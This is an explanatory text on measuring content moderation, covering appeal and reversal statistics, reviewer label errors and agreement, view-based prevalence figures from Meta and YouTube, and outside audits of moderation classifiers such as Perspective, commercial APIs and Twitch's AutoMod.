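Users who appeal check removals for free, but the share of removals reversed on appeal can be far from the share that were wrong. Suppose that users appeal 10% of the 2,000 wrongly removed posts, and that the service restores 80% of those, or 160 posts. Suppose also that users appeal 3% of the 38,000 correctly removed posts, and that all of those appeals fail. The service will have reversed 0.4% of all removals and 12% of those appealed, although 5% of all removals were wrong.

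Real counts also leave the error rate unknown. For one quarter reported by early 2025, YouTube's *Appeals* listed 9,456,987 removed videos, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. YouTube therefore reinstated about 15% of the videos whose owners appealed, but only 0.8% of those it removed. Treating 15% as the error rate assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone whose video was removed, while treating 0.8% as the error rate assumes that the 95% who didn't appeal had no valid complaint. A professional video-maker who depends on advertising will appeal almost any removal, but a teenager whose joke is removed may not bother.

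The number of reversals can also differ from the number of mistakes a company admits. Meta may restore a post with a malicious link once the link becomes harmless, according to its page *Restored content*. One successful appeal can also restore many copies of the same post. Some decisions are never counted because Meta offers no appeal for violations with extreme safety concerns, such as child exploitation imagery, as *Appealed content* explains. On the same page, Meta warns against treating appeal numbers as a measure of accuracy.

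Missed violations are even less visible, because someone whose post wrongly stayed up has no reason to complain. Other users can report the post, and Meta lets them appeal if it takes no action, but its enforcement report leaves out those appeals. If everyone who sees a post approves of it, as may happen in a private group, nobody will report it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the prevalence they measured by sampling.

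In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that reversals on appeal give a valid lower bound on the number of wrong removals, though they are useless as an estimate of it. If the service reversed 160 removals because they were wrong when it made them, then at least 160 removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. That bound is not very informative in the example, where the real number is 2,000, but such a bound becomes informative if a service has promised a certain precision in advance. The paper imagines a million removals, a promise that no more than 3% will be wrong, and 47,000 reversals. Some of those reversals may be favours or responses to new evidence. But the promise allows only 30,000 wrong removals, so the service would have broken it unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (about 36.2%) were of that kind.

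Confirmed reports set a similar limit on recall. If user reports lead the example service to remove 3,000 posts that its classifier missed, then recall cannot exceed 40,000 out of 43,000, or 93%, even if all the classifier's removals were correct. The count of removals must include every route by which the service takes down that kind of violation, or the limit will be too low.

The paper also warns against using an audit's upper limit on wrong removals to detect bad moderation, because the limit rises as precision falls. An audit that finds a precision of 95%, give or take 1.4 points, implies at most about 2,500 wrong removals, so an auditor might treat more reversals than that as a sign of bad moderation. If precision fell to 80% and a new audit measured this correctly, the limit would rise to about 9,000 and reversals would not exceed it. When reversals do exceed the limit, the likely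 cause is an error in the audit or the records.

A low number of reversals, on the other hand, doesn't prove that few removals were wrong, and a service can reduce reversals by rejecting more appeals. Outsiders also can't run the check properly on the published totals, because Meta and YouTube count appeals and reversals by calendar quarter, and some of a quarter's reversals apply to removals from the quarter before.

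### Mistakes in the reference labels

So far we have assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognise every real violation but wrongly label 0.1% of acceptable posts as violations, which is still very good performance. The posts left up include 9,948,000 acceptable ones, so the reviewers would wrongly label 9,948 of them. The apparent number of misses would rise from 12,000 to nearly 22,000, and apparent recall would fall from 76% to 63%, although the classifier hasn't changed. In the simple random sample of 10,000 posts, the reviewers would report about 22 violations, about ten of them by mistake. A bigger sample wouldn't correct this, because the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the sample size.

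Mistaking acceptable posts for violations has little effect on measured precision, since a sample of 1,000 removed posts contains only about 50 acceptable ones. But if reviewers fail to recognise 5% of real violations, measured precision falls from 95% to about 90%. To know which of its figures to distrust, a service therefore has to find out how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen formula. If $\theta_L$ is the measured share of violations, $r$ the share of real violations that the labeller recognises and $f$ the share of acceptable posts that the labeller wrongly calls violations, then the true share is

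$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, $\theta_L$ is 0.22%, $f$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 1, so the correction gives the true rate of 0.12%. But the service has to know $f$, and estimating such a small rate is as hard as the original problem. If experts recheck 10,000 acceptable posts and find ten mistakes, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Across that range, the corrected number of misses varies from 3,600 to 17,200. Pinterest's team generally leaves its main figure uncorrected and monitors the labeller's errors separately.

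A cheaper remedy is to have more than one person label each post. Meta says that it may have two people label a sample, with a third to break ties. If each reviewer mislabels 0.1% of acceptable posts, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong about roughly three in a million of those posts. That would reduce the 9,948 false misses to about 30. The reduction depends heavily on the errors being independent, though. Reviewers with the same training tend to misread the same sarcastic posts, and a third vote does little to correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

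### When reviewers disagree

Some of these "mistakes" are disagreements. Services often report how often two reviewers give the same label, but that figure is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is. Two people who each flag 1% of posts completely at random will agree 98% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

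$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators gave the same label more than 97% of the time for both scams and adult content, but average kappa across languages was only 0.25 for scams, compared with 0.71 for adult content. Scams are hard to label consistently, and their rarity lowers kappa further.

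The usual way to settle such disagreements is to take a majority vote and treat the winning label as the truth. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, asked how classifiers would score if every annotator's considered opinion counted instead. Their largest test used 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected to help developers detect toxic language. Four to ten people had judged whether each comment was toxic.

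They first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips of the finger. Some people had unknowingly judged the same comment twice, which produced about 100,000 repeated labels. If an annotator departs from her usual answer with probability $p$, then two of her answers will differ with probability $d=2p(1-p)$, and so

$$p=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

For comments on which 55% to 60% of annotators agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives $p=0.176$. The method uses $p$ to remove the estimated noise, which turns a vote of six for "toxic" and four against into a split of about 65–35. It then draws new labels in those proportions and scores the classifier against all of them. A classifier that calls this comment toxic is right for about 65% of people.

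The headline fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best published model scored 0.95 on the ordinary majority labels. The 0.73 was the adjusted score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly, and so would have scored 1.0 on the ordinary test. No classifier could get a higher adjusted score on that data. When Gordon and colleagues tested one real model both ways, its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall dropped from 0.827 to 0.499, while its precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514.

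The imaginary classifier's adjusted accuracy was 99.7% at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but 79.5% on adult content and 62.6% on whether articles were credible. The ceiling depends on how one estimates the noise, and a second method put it at 0.81 for toxic comments instead of 0.73. On a small set of comments that people had judged at least three times, the adjustment closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary score and the ideal one, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably still noise.

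These annotators gave their opinion of a comment, whereas a moderator applies a written rule, so a moderator's decision isn't wrong just because many annotators disagree with it. But moderators who apply rules also disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum in which expert moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements about toxic comments. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside different but compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from errors or compatible answers, and most of the rest came from reasonable differences in how they read the comments.

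*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that disagreement in HateXplain, a public set of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, is concentrated at the boundary between hateful and offensive, which accounts for 42.6% of it. Services have to draw roughly the same boundary when they decide whether to remove a post or tolerate it. Training models on the full spread of votes, or modelling each annotator separately, did not restore accuracy there. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that agreement is low even within a single community. If that is right, hiring a few reviewers from the affected group will not produce one correct label either.

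A service could at least publish how its reviewers' votes split. Suppose three reviewers judge each of the 1,000 sampled removals. All three find a violation in 800 posts, and two of the three find one in another 150. Two of the three consider 30 posts allowed, and all three consider the remaining 20 allowed. Measured against the majority vote, precision is 95%, but the average reviewer agrees with only 91% of the removals. A user whose post is among the 150 might want to know that one of the three reviewers considered it allowed.

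### The rules, the law and the instructions

Even reviewers who agree perfectly may be applying the wrong standard. The precision and recall in the example measure agreement with the service's own rules. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly adopt the same restriction, counting a removal as "wrong" only if it conflicts with the platform's policy, whatever others think of that policy.

The law and a service's rules prohibit different posts. Suppose that 5,000 of the day's 50,000 violations are also illegal, and that the classifier removes 4,800 of them and nothing else that is illegal. Judged by the law, its recall is 96% but its precision is only 12%, because most of what it removes is lawful spam, nudity or rudeness that the service is entitled to ban. Some content is also illegal but allowed by the service's rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) count more than 27 million restrictions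 on such content under local laws in the second half of 2025, many of them automatic blocks in Indonesia. Because a removal can be correct by one standard and mistaken by the other, an error rate means little until the service says which standard its reviewers used.

Reviewers follow instructions that turn a general rule into something they can apply in half a minute. If the rule bans threats, for instance, the instructions might say to flag any post that names a person and a weapon. A classifier trained on the resulting labels will learn to remove film reviews that mention both, and reviewers with the same instructions will mark those removals as correct. Measured precision could be close to 100%. Only somebody who compared the labels with the rule would notice the problem.

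Changes to the instructions also change the figures. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. A change in the rules has a similar effect. YouTube's *Views* says the company's equivalent figure will rise if it bans a new type of content. To compare two periods fairly, a service has to relabel old samples by the new standard, as Dobi and colleagues periodically do at Pinterest.

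### Counting views instead of posts

These last figures do not count posts. When Meta and YouTube report how much rule-breaking content they have, they count how often people see it. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the term as the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content. With $C_j$ for the number of views of post $j$, and $Y_j$ equal to 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if not, this is

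$$\text{prevalence by views}=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

In the example, suppose that posts left up, including the 12,000 missed violations, get 100 views each on average, and that nobody sees the other 38,000 violations before they come down. Prevalence by views is then 0.12%. If one missed post gets 2 million views, prevalence rises to 0.32%, although recall hasn't changed. Prevalence by views is a sensible measure of harm if harm grows with the size of the audience, as Meta says it assumes, but it is less suitable for threats, which can do harm even if only the target sees them.

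To produce the figure, Meta samples views and has reviewers label the post behind each one. For some types of violation, it samples more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups if they get more views there than in the main feed. It publishes a 95% range, such as 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For very rare violations it gives only an upper limit, because a sample with no violations doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If 10,000 randomly sampled views contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The measurement leaves out private messages and covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views.

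YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which it estimates by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. When YouTube first published the rate in 2021, *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16% to 0.18%, down by more than 70% from 2017, and attributed much of the drop to machine learning. According to YouTube, the rate excludes spam and any livestreams that don't remain available as ordinary videos afterwards.

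Google commissioned Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. He described five strata, four based on a classifier's score and one for videos without a score, and illustrated the method with about 4,000 sampled views a day. In his made-up but realistic population, the safest stratum holds 80% of views but gets about half of the sample, while the riskiest holds 1% and gets 6%. One day's estimate is rough, at 0.20% give or take about 0.11 points. Averaging over a quarter brings the margin down to about 0.01 points. For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube's published estimate was 0.18%, with just that margin. (Barnett's conclusion gives the rate itself as 0.01%, apparently by confusing it with the margin of error.)

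Barnett judged the sampling sound, and the evidence he presents supports that. But he had no access to the underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. YouTube says that the confidence intervals do not account for reviewers' mistakes, which is a serious omission when the published rate is only 0.18%. If reviewers wrongly called 0.1% of acceptable videos violations, those mistakes alone would add about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the published margin and more than half of the published rate. The narrow interval shows that YouTube samples enough videos, but not how much of the 0.18% reflects actual violations.

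A falling rate could also mean that the classifier has improved, that people who break the rules have moved to another service, or that the rules have become narrower. The rate does not measure over-moderation, so a service could bring it to zero by removing everything. It therefore makes sense to publish the rate with a measure of precision, as Meta began to do in 2025.

Language models are taking over much of the labelling. At Pinterest they label samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a single policy, where human review allowed only monthly or quarterly measurements. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy on expert-labelled examples. Samples this large largely solve the problem of small counts, leaving the labels as the main source of error. The Pinterest team says that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changing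 topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling does.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI tools to help measure prevalence, and it credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity. If the model that labels the sample resembles the one that moderates the posts, both may miss the same violations. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from its enforcement models and has people recheck a random part of each day's sample. Without such checks, a labeller that overlooked half of the 12,000 misses in the example would raise measured recall from 76% to 86%, and labelling more posts would make the wrong figure look more certain.

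## Testing a moderation service from the outside

An outsider who cannot see a company's logs can often still submit posts to its classifier and see the results. This is easiest when a vendor offers classification through an API, which lets another program submit text and receive scores. The tester submits posts that people have already labelled and counts the errors. Sorting the posts by the group they mention gives separate error rates for, say, posts about Muslims and posts about women. To learn whether a particular word affects the score, the tester changes only that word and submits the post again. The tester can also estimate how much each word adds to the score by resubmitting the post with many different combinations of words hidden.

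The resulting error rates apply to the posts the tester chose. Test sets usually contain far more hate speech than a platform's real stream of posts, and often harder cases, so the rates are better for comparing services, or groups within one service, than for predicting how many mistakes a platform makes in a day.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied black-box testing to hate speech, and many later tests follow its model. The team worried that a classifier could do well on ordinary test data by following crude rules, such as treating the name of a minority as a sign of hate. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 tests, each for one kind of expression. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble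 them, such as "I love immigrants". Five people judged every sentence. The team dropped any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

Two of the harmless kinds, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, recur in later audits. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate speech, often by quoting it. The team tried the tests on Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter. The table shows the share of sentences each classified correctly.

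| Test | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja looked much better on counter-speech, but it let through nearly every threat. It mostly flagged slurs. A tester who tried only the harmless sentences would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

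The sentences average about nine words. Most come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so one badly handled template can produce several failures. A deployer also can't learn from the percentages how often such sentences occur in practice. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

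### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective in 2024, with more than five million queries and four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen contain a lot of implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or openly hostile words. Language models wrote much of ToxiGen.

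Each cell below gives the false positive rate first, then the share of hateful posts that the service missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
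| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper prints a miss rate of 33.2%. That doesn't fit its accuracy of 70.3% on a set that is half hateful, which implies about 54%.)

All five services missed a lot of implicit hate. On ToxiGen, Google missed the least, but it still missed more than a third of the hateful sentences and flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences. Much of that came from the threshold for flagging a sentence, since Perspective usually gave hateful sentences higher scores than harmless ones (its ROC AUC was 0.83).

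Because roughly half the text in the datasets is hateful, about 92% of Amazon's flags on Civil Comments were correct. If 1% of comments were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

Jigsaw reports an ROC AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on three other datasets. Even an honestly reported vendor figure may apply only to text similar to the vendor's own.

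For each group they mixed the posts about it with an equal number drawn at random and computed the ROC AUC again. These are the results on ToxiGen:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
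| Jewish | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Google's service did no better than guessing on sentences about Jewish and Muslim people, and worse on those about disabled people. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Some of the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance, since the set has only 202 sentences about women and 360 about Black people. On Civil Comments, Amazon and Perspective performed much more evenly across groups. Both scored between 0.85 and 0.98 for every group, and their scores for LGBTQIA+ people were the lowest or close to it.

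### Changing one word at a time

A service may do badly on posts about a group because those posts are harder or their labels are worse. The second experiment removed most of this difficulty by keeping the sentence and changing the group. Hartmann and colleagues took 34 words for marginalised groups, replaced each with a counterpart such as "straight" for "gay", and subtracted one score from the other:

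$$d=s(x_{\text{straight}})-s(x_{\text{gay}})$$

A negative $d$ means the word for the marginalised group raised the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, so $d$ is −0.06.

The experiment used 25,738 pairs of short artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score at every service in both sets. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the umbrella term. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than the word "white". Overall, swapping the words changed OpenAI's scores least. Amazon's scores changed most with words for Muslims and Jews, though not in hateful sentences. The results for disability were not usable because the artificial sentences never mention it and only 31 of the HateXplain posts do.

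A swap can also change a post's meaning. One post complained that the Muslim world was exploiting Christians, and after the swap it accused the Christian world of exploiting Christians. A classifier might reasonably score the two differently. The artificial sentences, such as "Being gay is great", avoid this problem, but people rarely post sentences like these on their own.

### Estimating what each word contributes

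For the third experiment they used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are words. If $f(S)$ is the score when the service sees only the words in $S$ and a mask covers the rest, the contribution of word $i$ in a sentence with the set of words $N$, $n$ in all, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

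A word's contribution is the average change in the score when that word is unmasked, taken over every order in which the words could be unmasked. Suppose a classifier scores the text "gay neighbours" at 0.1 with both words masked, 0.5 with only "gay" visible, 0.1 with only "neighbours" visible and 0.4 with both visible. "Gay" adds 0.4 if it is unmasked first and 0.3 if it is unmasked second, so its contribution is 0.35. The contribution of "neighbours" is −0.05, and the two contributions add up to the total rise of 0.3.

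A 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of visible and masked words, so the software estimates the average from a sample of them. Hartmann and colleagues still needed over a million queries, although they analysed only the sentences in HateXplain and ToxiGen that the services got wrong. In the harmless sentences that services flagged, the names of groups were among the words that raised scores most. At OpenAI these included "gay", "muslim" and "jews", and at Google group names made up 26 of the top 50 words. In the hateful sentences that services missed, cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the score.

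Two members of the team then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9%, depending on the service. Reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs made up as much as 10%. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech, which *HateCheck* measures.

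The readers also disagreed with some of the labels, judging 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless. They were unsure about many more, and they agreed with one another moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The word swaps are therefore the strongest evidence that these services rely on group names, because showing that a name changed the score requires no labels.

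### A fairness test with a different ranking

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google and a fourth vendor, Clarifai, and came to a nearly opposite view of who was fair. Their main measure, the demographic parity difference, compares how often a service flags comments about two groups:

$$\big|P(\text{flag}\mid\text{group A})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{group B})\big|$$

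They applied it to public comments from Jigsaw that mention a single group, and to 1,147 political comments from left-wing and right-wing forums on Reddit. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps: 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. Google's gaps were about as small as those of a program that flagged comments at random.

Both studies can be right, because the formula ignores whether a comment deserved its flag. If people write more abuse about gay people than about straight people, a perfect classifier will show a gap between the groups, while one that flags at random won't. Achara and Chhabra tried to allow for this by repeating the comparison using only comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group. But a negative comment need not be abusive, and that classifier may be biased too. A less flattering explanation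 for Google's small gaps is that it flagged a great many comments about every group, which tends to make the groups' rates similar. The researchers counted a comment as unsafe if any of Google's 16 categories scored at least 0.5, and those categories include health, finance and politics. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made Perspective look fairer and Google less fair.

They also had a language model reword each comment and checked whether the services gave the same answer. The share of comments flagged changed by 5 to 32 percentage points, with the largest change at OpenAI. For every service except Google, most changed answers went from unsafe to safe. Translating a sentence into German and back had much less effect. Some of the new answers were correct, because rewording sometimes made a harmful comment harmless. A manual check found that this had happened to 19 of 200 comments from Jigsaw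 and 16 of 100 from Reddit. One rewrite changed "nasty woman" to the more complimentary "fierce woman".

### Twitch's chat filter

The tests so far used classifiers that vendors offer to other companies. A platform's own moderation is harder to test, because posting thousands of hateful messages exposes other people to them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this on the live-streaming site Twitch by opening channels that nobody else watched. Each Twitch streamer has a chat and can configure a filter called AutoMod, which holds suspicious messages for a moderator to review. One automated account sent messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod stopped, along with the reason given.

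Researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through Twitch's AutoMod, with the relevant filters at their strictest. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and let through 84% of the non-hateful ones. It caught 41% of the hateful comments in DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, but only 19% in SBIC and 6% to 7% in the two datasets of implicit hate. Open language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions did far better on the same task.

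The team then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, all without slurs, and replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur. AutoMod stopped all 110. To test whether it also stops acceptable messages, they had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions, a use that Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod stopped 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These results are good evidence that it relies on particular words. The researchers chose expressions likely to trigger AutoMod, so the 89.5% is not an estimate of how often it stops harmless messages in general.

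AutoMod also seemed to classify each message independently. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. Small spelling changes got past it in many cases, though not for the most common slurs.

Even in their own channels, the researchers were not testing AutoMod in isolation. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, reached neither the chat nor the moderator's queue. The team suspected that a separate, site-wide filter had removed them first, but couldn't confirm it. Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, so the team had to create 30. The test messages broke Twitch's terms of service, and the team relied on an American court ruling that it says protects such research. It told Twitch about the results before publishing. The study covers only English text, and its labels come from the datasets' annotators, who were not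 applying Twitch's rules.

### The cost of queries

Hartmann and colleagues list low prices per post. Microsoft charged $0.40 for 1,000 queries, while OpenAI and Perspective were free. A million comments of 300 characters would have cost $1,500 at Google's rate. Time can limit testing more than price does. Perspective normally accepted one query a second, and the word-by-word analysis took two weeks on Perspective and Microsoft's service. Shukla's team sent 0.43 messages a second on Twitch, so 107,000 messages would take almost three days without a break.

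A tester can save queries by choosing them well. A team again led by David Hartmann describes a method called BAFA for doing so (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*). The quantity they want is the difference in ROC AUC between two groups. After querying a first batch of posts, the tester trains small models of their own to imitate the service. Many different models could reproduce the scores seen so far to within a tolerance $\lambda$:

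$$\mathcal H_\lambda=\{h:\ |h(x_i)-s_i|\le\lambda\ \text{ for every queried post } x_i\}$$

where $s_i$ is the score the service returned. Among these, the software looks for the model with the largest gap between the groups, $h_{\max}$, and the one with the smallest, $h_{\min}$. The true gap should lie between the two. The next queries go to the posts on which $|h_{\max}(x)-h_{\min}(x)|$ is largest, because the service's answers there will rule out the most possibilities. The tester repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

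On Civil Comments, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. For a looser target of 0.05, they needed 80 and 452. The researchers had built the classifier themselves instead of testing a commercial service, and had flipped training labels to give it a large gap of about 0.14. In a second trial, GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the researchers compared its results for men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries in this trial, and stratified sampling needed 1,748.

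The researchers knew the true gap, so they could tell when the error was small enough. A real tester would have to rely on the range. The range contained the true gap 95% of the time on Civil Comments but only 33% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini, which the small imitating models resembled less. When the range missed the true gap, it missed by only about 0.01 on average, but it is not a confidence interval in the usual sense.

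BAFA also needs labels for the whole pool of about 50,000 posts, so it reduces the number of queries but not the labelling, and it retrains its models repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing. At Microsoft's old price, the 5,812 queries it saved would have cost $2.32. It makes more sense for services that are slow or expensive, or for tests that are repeated often. On Twitch, sending 5,956 messages would take nearly four hours, while sending 144 would take less than six minutes. However, BAFA currently needs scores, and Twitch's AutoMod gives only decisions.

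### When the service changes between tests

A vendor can retrain its classifier without telling anyone. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected studies that relied on Perspective. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored with the same service before September 2020. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%).

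Researchers had used such scores to rank language models by how toxic their output was. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, covered 37 models at the time and was about six months old. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, the toxicity results changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same. Older output usually scored as less toxic on the new version, so a newly published method could seem to beat an old one merely because it was scored later.

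Rescoring shows that the service changed, but not whether it improved. The new version may have stopped flagging harmless text or begun to miss abuse, and it takes human labels to tell which. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers record the date of every score, publish the text they scored, and never compare old scores with new ones. For a running benchmark, they suggest a control set, a fixed collection of texts to resubmit whenever someone adds a model. If the control set's scores have changed, everything else needs rescoring. An outside auditor can use a control set in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but those figures are now more than two years old.

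### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore anything with it. Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate to another service. It says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool like Perspective. On the support forum of Discourse, a forum software company, people who asked what to use instead were advised to switch to general language models.

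That may suit a forum, which only needs new comments moderated. Researchers lose more, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). They found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate the output of language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager also named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as users. After the shutdown, nobody can check those scores or extend the comparisons to new models.

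*Bye Bye Perspective API* preserves some of Perspective's output by releasing its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive holds only identifiers and scores, so users have to find the texts themselves, and some may have disappeared. People will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but they will no longer be able to change a word and see how the score changes, as in the experiment that revealed the effect of "gay".

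The replacements for Perspective have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, as Perspective was, and the model behind its "latest" label can change in the same way. But testers can download the weights of models such as Llama Guard and keep a copy that nobody else can change. Written instructions define what these models count as a violation, so testers have to save the instructions too.

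## What outputs cannot reveal

A failed test shows that a classifier makes a certain kind of mistake, but a passed test is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Sometimes the tester can resolve the doubt by submitting more posts. But more posts won't help if the labels are wrong or if the company has changed only what the tester can see.

### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor checks $n$ randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is $p$ and the decisions are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

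$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

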